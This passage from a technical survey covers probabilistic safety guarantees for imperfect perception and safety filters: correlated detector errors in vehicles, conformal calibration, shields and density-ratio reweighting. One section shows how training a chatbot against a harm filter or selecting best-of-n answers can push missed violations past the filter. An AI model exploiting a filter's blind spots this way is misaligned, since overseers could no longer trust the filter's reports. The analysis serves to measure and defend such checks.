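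Clustered errors lower the risk here because a run that has already failed cannot fail again. The same is true in Badithela and colleagues' example of a car approaching a pedestrian at speed 10. The car must react correctly at all ten steps, and with independent reports it stops correctly in only 9% of runs. But the pedestrian doesn't change during the run. If the detector gave the same report at every step, the car would stop correctly in the 67% of runs where that report was "pedestrian".

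### Failures that take several errors

Many systems can tolerate a single error. Suppose a car fails to brake in time only if its detector misses an obstacle in three successive pictures, and the detector misses obstacles in 1% of pictures. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the detector misses every obstacle in fog and none otherwise, the probability is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher.

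Even partial dependence matters. Suppose fog covers 1% of runs and the detector misses half the pictures in it. To keep the overall miss rate at 1%, the detector must miss about 0.5% of the other pictures. The probability of three misses in a row is then about 0.01 · 0.5³, or 0.125%, which is still 1,250 times what it would be if the misses were independent.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through a realistic case in which a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. A laser-based detector scans the road ten times per second, and a tracking program remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. After that, in the worst case, about half a second without braking makes a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed scans out of at most 55.

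On 1,479 ordinary scans, the detector missed 5.2% of the cars directly ahead, and the researchers used an upper limit of 6.7% to allow for sampling error. For crowded scenes, they had only 67 scans and used a limit of 11%. They treated the misses as independent and calculated the binomial probability of 14 or more misses in 55 scans. This probability was about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary approaches and about 1 in 500 for crowded ones, or about 1 in 10,000 overall.

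Without assuming independence, the same data support only a much weaker bound. At a miss rate of 6.7%, an approach has on average 55 · 0.067 = 3.7 misses. If every failure requires at least 14 misses, at most 3.7/14, or 26%, of approaches can fail. The independence assumption accounts for nearly all of the difference between 26% and 1 in 87,000.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is wrong for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose it never recognises one in every 1,000 stopped cars. This would add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, well within the allowance for sampling error. But it would make the failure probability at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the overall figure.

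*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this concern with a simulation of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expects that overestimating distance in one picture makes an overestimate in the next more likely. It recommends that developers show the system is safe under such dependence unless they have strong arguments against dependence, and calls independence the most optimistic case they can hope for. This is sound advice for braking, where the danger comes from repeated overestimates. But where any single error is fatal, assuming independence is more pessimistic than assuming positive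 dependence.

### What a confusion matrix leaves out

A confusion matrix counts pictures without recording their order. Shuffling all the pictures from 1,000 runs would break up the streaks of misses but leave the matrix unchanged. A Markov chain built from the matrix therefore draws the error at each step independently of earlier errors. In the fog example, it would give one in a million even if the test data contained the right share of fog.

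The model of the aircraft's runtime guard has the same weakness, because it treats repeated rejections as independent. Yet Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could slow down or alert an operator after several rejections in a row, because they could indicate a serious sensor failure or bad weather.

Intervals around the entries do not solve the problem, because intervals from pooled data narrow toward the average over all weather. An interval model would cover persistent fog if its intervals included the detector's miss rate in fog. Peper and colleagues collect their data as whole runs, so the data show how long errors last, but their model of the system samples the surrounding conditions anew at each time step.

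Comparing the model's prediction with complete runs is one way to check whether this matters. Cleaveland and colleagues' widened intervals passed this test in the CARLA simulator. But the simulation had only one type of obstacle, so the result provides little evidence about roads where some obstacles are persistently hard to see.

### A separate matrix for each condition

If fog explains why misses occur together, the analyst can use one confusion matrix for fog and another for clear weather. The failure probability is then

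P(failure) = Σ P(condition) · P(failure | condition), summed over the conditions.

For the detector that always fails in fog and never fails otherwise, this gives 1% · 1 + 99% · 0 = 1%, which is correct.

Watson and colleagues extend this to runs in which the conditions change. They call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a *scenario*, and they summarise each scenario by two sets of probabilities. For every starting state s, b(s) is the probability of failing during the scenario, and A(s, s′) is the probability of reaching its end without failure in state s′. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

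A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

The second formula adds the failures in the first scenario to those in the second, which starts from the state in which the first one left the system. An analyst computes each summary once and can then combine the summaries in any order.

For the taxiing aircraft, the researchers used separate matrices for bright and dark pictures. Each matrix covers position and heading together, so the model no longer treats position errors and heading errors as independent. The two matrices differ greatly. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified both position and heading correctly in 964 bright pictures and mistook the heading for left in 44. In dark pictures, it classified both correctly in 499 and mistook the heading for left in 621.

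Each scenario lasts 20 steps. The table gives the highest failure probability over all starts in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the first and second scenario | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled, pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model uses a single matrix, as if the lighting were redrawn at random before every picture. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. It might still be a fair average, since the average would be about 29% if half of all runs were bright throughout and half were dark throughout. But an airport would need the separate figures for bright and dark runs to see the benefit of restricting the system to daylight.

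Watson and colleagues' other example is a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from 21 laser measurements. The conditions are the types of track segment, and the car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment. From a similarly good start, it fails in up to 33.8% of runs with four left turns and 6.9% of runs with four right turns. It never fails on four straights.

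A right turn followed by two straights and a left turn has a failure probability of 51.4%, which is higher than for four left turns. Apparently the right turn leaves the car badly placed for the left one. When cars mostly start on the right side of the track, the failure probability for four left turns is up to 80.4%. Multiplying separate success rates for each segment would miss this effect, but the summaries include it because they record where the car ends up.

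When nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, the researchers look for a condition on the starting state that every scenario preserves. If each scenario that starts under this condition fails with a probability of at most ε, then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

This is the formula for independent errors, but the proof doesn't assume independence. It requires only that each scenario's failure probability is at most ε, given that the earlier ones ended safely. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 1%, which limits the failure probability to 9.6% over ten scenarios, or 200 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues found a condition with ε = 30.6%, so the limit is 84% after five scenarios. For the racing car, ε is 74% per segment, or 13% on tracks without left turns. The researchers say that the bounds are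 not tight, and that the high failure probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

The method also depends on someone naming the right conditions. Within each scenario, the model still draws the error at each step independently, so it covers errors that persist because of darkness but not those that persist because of a dirty lens or an unusual car. The racing car's controller is always given the type of segment it is on, which a real controller would have to detect.

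### Whole runs as data points

Developers can avoid modelling how errors within a run depend on each other by treating each run as a single data point. Suppose they have 99 recorded conversations that each contain at least one harmful answer. The filter fails on a conversation if it accepts any of the harmful answers, so they score each conversation by the lowest score among its harmful answers. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 conversation scores. By the ranking argument of conformal calibration, the filter fails on the next such conversation with probability at most 5%, no matter how its errors within the conversation are related.

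For a car that fails after three successive misses, the developers take the highest detection score in each stretch of three successive pictures, since one detection is enough to prevent a failure. The run's score is the lowest of these values. In both examples, the ranking argument assumes that a new threshold wouldn't change the later course of the run.

Tabbara and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller first and then running the complete system. In their simulation, a car overtakes a slower vehicle while another comes toward it, and a learned filter takes over when it predicts danger. They run the final system from N independently chosen starts and count the k runs that end in a collision or off the road. The estimated limit on the failure probability of the next run is

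(k + 1)/(N + 1).

If the true failure probability is q, the average value of k is Nq, so the average value of the formula is (Nq + 1)/(N + 1), which is never less than q. A single set of runs can still give a value below q.

Without the filter, the car failed in 23 of 50 trials (46%). With an ensemble of five filters, it failed in two of 50 (4%). For that result, the formula gives 5.9%, and the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is 12%. The researchers compared several filters and settings in trials of this size, so a certificate for the best one should come from new runs.

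Showing a failure probability below 0.1% per run at 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 300,000 decisions at 100 decisions per run. If a single error makes a run fail, using the union bound takes about as many decisions, because it requires showing an error rate below 0.001% per decision, which takes about 300,000 independent decisions without an error.

Testing whole runs instead of single decisions takes extra data, and much more of it when a failure requires several errors. Salay and colleagues obtained their failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1,546 scans. Confirming it with whole runs would take about 30,000 approaches to a stopped car without a failure.

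The runs must also be independent, or at least exchangeable. If developers record 500 runs on one clear afternoon, they have 500 data points about the traffic but hardly more than one about the weather. The result is also an average over runs, so it can hide a dangerous condition, as an average over pictures can. If 1% of runs are foggy, a test of 300 runs will include only about three in fog.

A certificate based on whole runs applies only to the controller, run length and mix of conditions tested. If the developers change the controller, they need new runs. With a Markov chain, they can often keep the confusion matrices and repeat only the calculation.

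## When the system changes the inputs its checker sees

Suppose a filter missed 5% of the violations in its test. Developers then train a chatbot against the filter until they can prove that the filter accepts every answer the chatbot gives. If the chatbot produces any violations, the filter accepts them all, so its miss rate m on this chatbot's answers is 100%. The probability of rejection, P(R), is zero, so the right-hand side of the earlier bound on the base rate, b ≤ P(R)/(1 − m), becomes 0/0. Using the 5% from the test would instead give b = 0, which would mean that the chatbot never produces a violation, even if it does.

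Both miss rates are correct. The 5% rate is an average over the violations in the test set, and training against the filter has replaced those violations with others. Any step that favours answers the filter accepts can have the same effect, including picking the best-scoring of several answers.

The problem is smaller if the checker judges only what comes into the system, as the stop-sign network does in Xie and colleagues' example. Training the driving network doesn't change the signs along the road, so if the car provably slows down for every sign the checker recognises, the measured miss rate still bounds the failure rate, at least for the first sign. After that, the car's driving affects the distance and angle from which its camera sees the next sign.

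### A limit from the density ratio

Let P be the distribution of answers in the test and Q the distribution in use, after training or selection. The *density ratio* w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times likelier an answer x is in use than in the test. If it is never larger than W, then

Q(V and A) = Σ w(x) · P(x) ≤ W · P(V and A) = W · m · b,

where the sum runs over all violations that the checker accepts. If the system delivers only accepted answers, the left-hand side is its violation rate. Both m and b belong to the test distribution, where developers can measure them. The bound assumes that whether an answer is a violation doesn't depend on how the system came to give it.

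For the filter in the earlier example, with a 5% miss rate and a 1% base rate, m · b is 0.05%. The violation rate in use is then at most 0.5% if W is 10, and at most 5% if W is 100. At W = 2,000 the bound reaches 100% and is useless. If an operator doesn't know b and uses m alone, the bound reaches 100% at W = 20.

A proof that the filter accepts every answer puts no limit on W. The trained chatbot might always give answers that the original model would have given once in a billion times. Developers can still measure the violation rate by labelling a sample of the trained chatbot's answers, but the filter contributes nothing to that result.

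### Discarding rejected answers

Some kinds of selection do limit W, such as discarding rejected answers and drawing new ones until the filter accepts one. Every accepted answer becomes 1/P(A) times as likely as before, where P(A) is the share of answers the filter accepts. The bound becomes m · b/P(A), which is exactly the residual violation rate. The example filter accepts about 97% of answers, so W is only 1.03. If it accepted 1% of answers and m · b were still 0.05%, 5% of the delivered answers would be violations.

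In practice, a system stops after some number of draws, n. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that such a system submits a correct answer when it chooses at random among the accepted ones. The same formula, applied to violations, gives

P(violation delivered) = (m · b/P(A)) · (1 − (1 − P(A))ⁿ).

It applies to one prompt at a time, and prompts differ. Suppose the model gives only violations in response to some prompt, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the filter. A single draw then delivers a violation with probability 5%, but repeated drawing raises this to 64% after 20 draws and to near certainty after 100.

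*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies this problem with programs that pass imperfect tests. When a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of samples is zero for almost all the models, meaning it is better not to use them.

### Choosing the best-scoring of n answers

A system can also draw n answers and deliver the one with the lowest harm score, a method called *best-of-n*. An answer x can be delivered only if it is among the n drawn, which happens with probability at most n · P(x). W is therefore at most n, and the delivered answer is an accepted violation with probability at most n · m · b.

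The worst case is a filter that gives its very best scores to the violations it misses. A single one among the n answers then wins. With m · b at 0.05%, the bound is close to this worst case until n becomes large:

| Answers drawn | Bound | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 63% |

Selection can also help if missed violations mostly score just below the rejection threshold, because it will usually pick better-scoring harmless answers instead. Iyengar proves that, as n grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. A filter's average miss rate gives little information about that region. Using several judges may not solve the problem, because their errors overlap. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong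 answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

Using the bound also requires many labels. To show at 95% confidence that best-of-100 delivers accepted violations less than 0.1% of the time, developers would need m · b below 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 labelled answers without an accepted violation. If they label the winners directly, they need only 2,995 labelled answers. The system must still generate about 300,000 answers to produce those winners, but that is usually much cheaper than having people label them all.

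Developers often describe the effect of best-of-n by its *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the delivered answers. The usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is an upper bound, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between the formula and the true value can be arbitrarily large. For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6, which corresponds to a typical ratio of 37, but a limit on rare violations must use the largest ratio, which can be 100.

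### A conformal shield for the taxiing aircraft

In a vehicle, the feedback happens at every step, because each action determines what the camera records next. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a version of the taxiing aircraft. It uses a *shield*, a program that blocks a controller's risky actions.

They first construct a shield for an aircraft that always knows its true state. For each state and action, the model checker PRISM computes the probability of failing within five steps if the aircraft takes that action and makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most λ. The researchers prove that the probability of failing within k steps is then at most

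1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ,

whichever allowed actions the controller chooses. The proof assumes that the aircraft starts in a state where the shield allows some action, and never reaches a *stuck* state, in which the shield blocks every action.

No better bound is possible in general, because a system that fails with probability λ at every step reaches it exactly. But the bound is weak for long runs. At the strictest setting tested, λ = 10%, it limits the probability of failure to 41% over five steps and 96% over 30. λ can't be made much smaller here, because each command in the aircraft model goes wrong 10% of the time. An aircraft that already points left has at least a 5% chance of turning further left and failing, whatever the command. With λ below 5%, the shield would block every action in that state. Even at λ = 5%, the bound for 30 steps is 79%.

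The real aircraft has only camera images, so Scarbro and colleagues calibrate the neural network to return a set of possible states instead of one. Ordinary conformal calibration guarantees that the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α for a new image from the same distribution as the calibration images. The *conformal shield* allows an action only if the first shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the set contains the true state, the first shield would therefore allow any action in that state that the conformal shield allows.

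However, the set of states the aircraft might be in may include some that call for opposite actions. For example, if the aircraft might be either far left and pointing left or far right and pointing right, no single action is safe in both cases.

The researchers tested the shield in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images from random positions and used 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. They then built a confusion matrix showing how often the network returned each set for each of 15 true states. PRISM used this matrix to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they applied the first shield to the network's single best estimate, and the aircraft never got stuck.

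The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure. With sets calibrated to contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. Some of the reduction in failures at these levels occurred because getting stuck ended a run before it could fail. Getting stuck may be acceptably safe for an aircraft that can stop on a taxiway and call an operator, but many vehicles have no such option. The probabilities are point estimates, based on an average of only 55 test images per state.

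### Calibration data from a different controller

The bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ doesn't apply to the conformal shield. Scarbro and colleagues would like to prove a local guarantee for it: with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action leads to failure with probability at most λ, assuming perfect perception and the safest choices from then on. They write that this would be straightforward if the calibration data came from the shielded system. But the data come from an unshielded system that chooses actions at random, and the shielded aircraft visits different states.

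Suppose the sets contain the true state for 99% of images near the centre line and 79% near the edge. If 80% of the calibration images come from near the centre, the average is 95%. For an aircraft that spends half its time near the edge, the average would be 89%, so its sets would be wrong more than twice as often as intended. A good shield might instead keep the aircraft near the centre, but only data from the shielded system could confirm that.

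A selection effect would remain even if the calibration data came from the right distribution. The 95% applies to all images, including those that leave the aircraft stuck. If the shield blocks every action for half of the correct sets and for none of the wrong ones, the aircraft acts on 52.5% of images, and 9.5% of those have a wrong set. This is the same calculation as for a filter that discards answers, with W = 1/0.525.

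Scarbro and colleagues propose to calibrate, run the shielded system, collect new data and repeat. They leave open whether this would establish the local guarantee. Each new calibration changes the shield and therefore the states the aircraft visits, so the process may not settle. They also leave a global guarantee, covering a whole run, to future work.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) proves a global guarantee for a different shield. The paper estimates the network's error rates separately for each true state, with a confidence interval around each rate. A new controller changes how often the aircraft visits a state, but not how often the network errs there. The shield tracks every probability distribution over the true state that fits the intervals and the reports so far. It allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield would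 allow that action with probability at least β under every one of these distributions. With a chosen confidence over the data, a run of H steps is then safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here γ is the lowest probability that an action allowed by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system in a designated set of safe states for one more step.

This guarantee is also weak for long runs. With γ = 1 and the strictest threshold tested, β = 95%, it promises only that 36% of 20-step runs are safe. The simulated taxiing runs went somewhat better than that. The table gives the results for 200 runs per shield, at the threshold that produced the fewest failures:

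| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the latest report | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Uses all reports, with point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Uses all reports, with intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The first shield has the fewest failures only because it stops nearly every run. None of the three would be acceptable in a real aircraft. Separate error rates also don't completely remove the controller's effect, because a state, like a bin of distances, can contain positions with different error rates.

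### Conformal methods for feedback

Statisticians have also adapted conformal calibration to data that depend on earlier data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) addresses *feedback covariate shift*, where a model learns from past cases and then influences which inputs come next, while the relation between an input and its true label stays the same. The paper's main example is protein design, where engineers train a model on measured proteins and use it to propose better ones. Another is self-driving cars that rely on computer vision.

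The method weights each past case by its density ratio. Because the model depends on the data, each ratio is computed as if the model had learned from the new case instead of the old one. The resulting sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, provided the model never proposes inputs that were impossible under the original distribution. The sets tend to grow as the new inputs move further from the old ones.

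Protein designers can often compute these density ratios because they choose both distributions. Nobody can write down the probability of a camera image, so the method is hard to apply to the taxiing aircraft. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) avoids density ratios by calibrating separately in each region of the input space. It then widens the error bounds according to the region's size, which requires a limit on how quickly the errors can change from one input to another.

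*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends feedback covariate shift to many rounds of learning and acting. The guarantee covers predictions about a given system, but developers usually want to choose among many systems. When they choose by estimated risk, they tend to pick systems whose risk they have underestimated.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this by limiting the density ratio in advance. They start with a safe policy π₀, such as an existing chatbot, and a new policy π that developers have optimised. The system then uses a mixture of the two, with probabilities proportional to

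min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x))

for each answer a to a prompt x. A small β keeps the system close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy. The method raises β step by step and stops before a weighted, cautious estimate of the violation rate exceeds the limit α. Language models assign a probability to every answer, so developers can compute the ratio, and they need true labels only for answers from policies they have already used.

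The expected violation rate is at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were replaced. In an experiment on designing artificial sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled model's proposals soon broke the constraints. The method kept this share under control, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits that high may be useful in a laboratory, but a safety filter needs much lower ones.

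Prinster and colleagues note that their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and prompts, and that it requires the distribution of prompts to stay the same. It also requires exact weights, which sum over every possible order of the data. Twenty cases have more than two quintillion orders, so in practice Prinster and colleagues use an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, propose a better approximation and a guarantee for the particular policy chosen. They compute upper confidence bounds on the risk that hold for all candidate policies at once, and allow only candidates whose bound is below the limit. In a simulated breast cancer diagnosis task with a 4% limit on missed cancers, the version of their method that controls the average risk stayed within the limit from the start,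 while competing methods needed more data.

The stronger guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and it requires every policy to give every action some minimum probability. With two possible diagnoses and a minimum of 5%, the density ratio can't exceed 19. A chatbot has so many possible answers that any such minimum would be tiny, and the bound on the ratio would be far too large to help. Guo and colleagues' experiment with a language model doesn't test the feedback. They used a fixed series of models, so the answers collected in one round didn't influence the next model.

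## Reweighting calibration data when the shift is known

The bound W · m · b uses only the largest density ratio, as if every violation had become W times as common. Developers who know the ratio for each case can get a tighter bound by weighting their calibration data to match the cases that arise in use.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Suppose a checker looks for pedestrians in the road, and a pedestrian counts as a violation. The checker misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% by night. In the test data, 90% of the pedestrians appear in daytime pictures, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 10% = 1.9%. In use, half of them appear at night, so the same checker has a miss rate of 0.5 · 1% + 0.5 · 10% = 5.5%.

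This is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs (covariates) changes but the right label for each input doesn't. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the assumption to a paper Shimodaira published in 2000.

Under *label shift*, only the share of violations changes, while violations and acceptable cases each look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

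Label shift changes the residual violation rate but not the miss rate, which depends only on what violations look like. For the earlier filter with a 5% miss rate, the residual rate rose from 0.05% to 1.26% when violations went from 1% to 20% of answers.

Lipton and colleagues estimate the new class shares from unlabelled data by inverting the classifier's confusion matrix. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction. With more classes, it can also help estimate the miss rate. For example, a text filter might miss 1% of insults and 10% of requests for help with fraud. If fraud rises from 10% to 50% of violations, the filter's overall miss rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%, although its miss rate for each category is unchanged. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reweights conformal calibration by class to correct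 for such changes.

### Weights for day and night

The weight of a violation is its density ratio, calculated among violations only. The table shows the weights for a test with 1,000 pedestrians.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations in the test | 90% | 10% |
| Share of violations in use | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 |
| Violations in the test | 900 | 100 |
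| Misses in the test | 9 | 10 |

The weighted miss rate divides the total weight of the misses by the total weight of all the violations:

(9 · 0.56 + 10 · 5) / (900 · 0.56 + 100 · 5) = 55/1,000 = 5.5%.

Developers usually can't tell which pictures from use contain pedestrians, but they can compare all the pictures from use with all the test pictures. If the right label for each picture x is unchanged, then

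Q(x | V)/P(x | V) = Q(x)/P(x) · P(V)/Q(V),

where P is the test distribution and Q the distribution in use. The last factor is the same for every violation, so it cancels from the weighted miss rate. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of daytime pictures and 5% of night-time ones. About 18% of all test pictures then come from the night, compared with 67% in use. The weights calculated from these shares are 0.41 and 3.67 instead of 0.56 and 5, but a miss at night still counts nine times as much as one by day.

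Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 night-time violations now count for as much as the 900 daytime ones. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 · 0.56² + 100 · 5²) ≈ 360.

The 1,000 violations are thus worth about 360 equally weighted ones. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the error of a weighted estimate shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size only if the average squared weight is finite. This result doesn't depend on the largest weight.

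The formula for n_eff uses only the weights, and here it overstates the effective sample size because more than half of the misses happened at night, where each counts nine times as much. The standard error of the 5.5% estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, the same as with about 220 violations drawn directly from use.

### Weighted conformal calibration

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal calibration to weighted data. Applied to a miss rate, their method uses only the calibration violations. It sets the threshold at the highest calibration score t for which

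(w_new + total weight of the calibration violations that score below t) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration violations) ≤ α.

Here w_new is the weight of the new case and α is the target miss rate. If all the weights are equal, the left-hand side is k/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal calibration.

To see why this works, suppose we pool the new violation with the n calibration violations and don't know which one is new. Without a shift, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability is proportional to the weight, so a night-time violation is nine times as likely to be the new one as a daytime violation. If the filter misses the new violation, its score is below t. By the rule, it then belongs to a lowest-scoring group that holds at most a share α of the total weight. The probability of this is at most α.

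The rule counts w_new among the misses because nobody knows the new case's rank in advance, so the rule assumes the worst possible score.

Suppose the target is 5% and there are 99 calibration violations, 89 from daytime and 10 from night-time. For a new daytime picture, up to eight daytime violations can fall below the threshold, but no night-time ones, since (0.56 + 8 · 0.56)/100 = 5%. For a new night-time picture, w_new alone is 4.8% of the total weight, so the threshold has to be the lowest of the 99 scores. Developers who want a single threshold can use the larger weight for every new case, which is stricter than necessary for daytime pictures.

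A separate conformal threshold for the night would need at least 19 night-time violations. The weighted method can work with 10 because its 5% miss rate is an average over day and night, so the rate at night may still be higher.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, using prediction intervals that should miss the true value 10% of the time. They resampled the test cases to create a shift with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals missed 17.8% of the shifted cases, and weighted intervals missed 9.2%. The weighted results varied more from split to split, as much as expected from their smaller effective sample size.

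### A bound with high confidence

As with ordinary conformal calibration, the 5% is also an average over calibration sets. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) reports a simulation with a 10% target in which a weighted rule of this kind exceeded the target for 43% of calibration sets.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for the calibration set that the developers have. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a name for guarantees of the form P(err ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ. The method uses *rejection sampling*, which keeps each calibration case with probability w/b, where w is the case's weight and b is the largest weight, and discards the rest. The remaining cases are independent draws from the distribution in use, so the exact binomial bound applies to them.

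In the pedestrian example, the method keeps every night-time violation and one in nine of the daytime ones. About 200 of the 1,000 violations remain, half from each time of day. If the checker misses 11 of them, the upper bound on its miss rate in use is about 9% at 95% confidence. The unweighted test, with 19 misses in 1,000, would give an upper bound of 2.8%, far below the true 5.5%. To meet a 5% limit at 95% confidence, developers could set a new threshold at which the checker misses at most four of the 200.

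The weights may be uncertain, so Park and colleagues also accept an interval for each weight. They take the worst case by giving every calibration example the checker gets wrong its highest possible weight and every example it gets right its lowest. If the intervals all contain the true weights with probability 1 − δ_w and the binomial bound has confidence 1 − δ_C, the final bound has confidence 1 − δ_C − δ_w.

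This worst case can be too pessimistic. Suppose the developers know only that between 40% and 60% of violations in use occur at night. The daytime weight is then between 0.44 and 0.67, and the night-time weight is between 4 and 6. If the misses get the highest weights and the catches get the lowest, the miss rate is 8.0%. But no single mix of day and night would produce those weights. Even with 60% of violations at night, the miss rate would be only 6.4%.

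Park and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers that return a set of possible labels. An error is a set that leaves out the true label. The limit on the error rate was 10%, with 99.999% confidence. For the first three rows of the table, they calibrated on a mixture of six image styles and tested on one. For the last row, they calibrated on ordinary photographs and tested on artificially distorted ones. The figures are average error rates over 100 trials.

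| Images in use | No weights | Weighted conformal | Rejection sampling with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| Distorted photographs | 12.7% | 11.1% | 6.1% |

Weighted conformal calibration should have kept the average error at or below 10%, but it didn't, probably because the weights were estimates, which its guarantee doesn't cover. Using intervals for the weights solved this problem but made the prediction sets larger. For infographics, the sets contained 216 of the 345 possible labels on average, compared with 36 without weights. A filter would similarly raise more false alarms.

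Rejection sampling is also random, so two analysts with the same data can get different thresholds. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, keeps all the weighted cases instead and calculates how much stricter the target must be to reach a given confidence. Which method is better depends on how common the large weights are. In one of the paper's examples, a subgroup with a weight of 21 makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the population in use. Rejection sampling keeps only about 240 of 5,000 calibration cases in this example. Its prediction intervals were 18% wider than those from an uncorrected weighted threshold, while Pournaderi's were 10% wider. In another example, many cases had weights close to the maximum of about 4, and rejection sampling gave the narrower intervals. It is probably the better choice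 for the pedestrian checker too, since half of the violations in use have the largest weight.

### Estimated weights

Few shifts are as simple as a change in how much a service runs at night, which an operator may know exactly. The usual way to estimate weights for other shifts is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs seen in use, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from use, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights this way on the aerofoil data, where the inputs have only five dimensions, and the estimated weights worked as well as the true ones.

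When the weights are estimated, the guarantee depends on their accuracy. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the error rate can exceed its target by at most the *total variation distance* between the reweighted calibration distribution and the real one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian checker estimate that 40% of violations in use occur at night, but the true share is 50%. The distance is 10 percentage points, so the error rate is at most 10 points above its target.

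The actual mistake is much smaller. The developers would estimate a miss rate of 0.6 · 1% + 0.4 · 10% = 4.6%, which is only 0.9 points too low. Lou and Luo prove a bound whose leading term is the error in the weights multiplied by how much the error rate varies between inputs. For the pedestrian checker, that term is 10% · (10% − 1%), or exactly 0.9 points. If the checker missed 5.5% of pedestrians both by day and by night, wrong weights would not change the estimate. Making a checker equally reliable in all conditions is therefore an alternative to estimating the shift accurately.

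Lou and Luo also propose a way to set the threshold. They multiply each case's weight by a random number, find the threshold that meets the target, and repeat this many times. They then choose a threshold strict enough for 95% of the repetitions. On pictures of clothing, they shifted the test set toward pictures that the classifier found difficult. The error rate was supposed to exceed 10% in at most 5% of trials:

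| Weights | Trials that exceeded the target |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| True weights | 7.0% |
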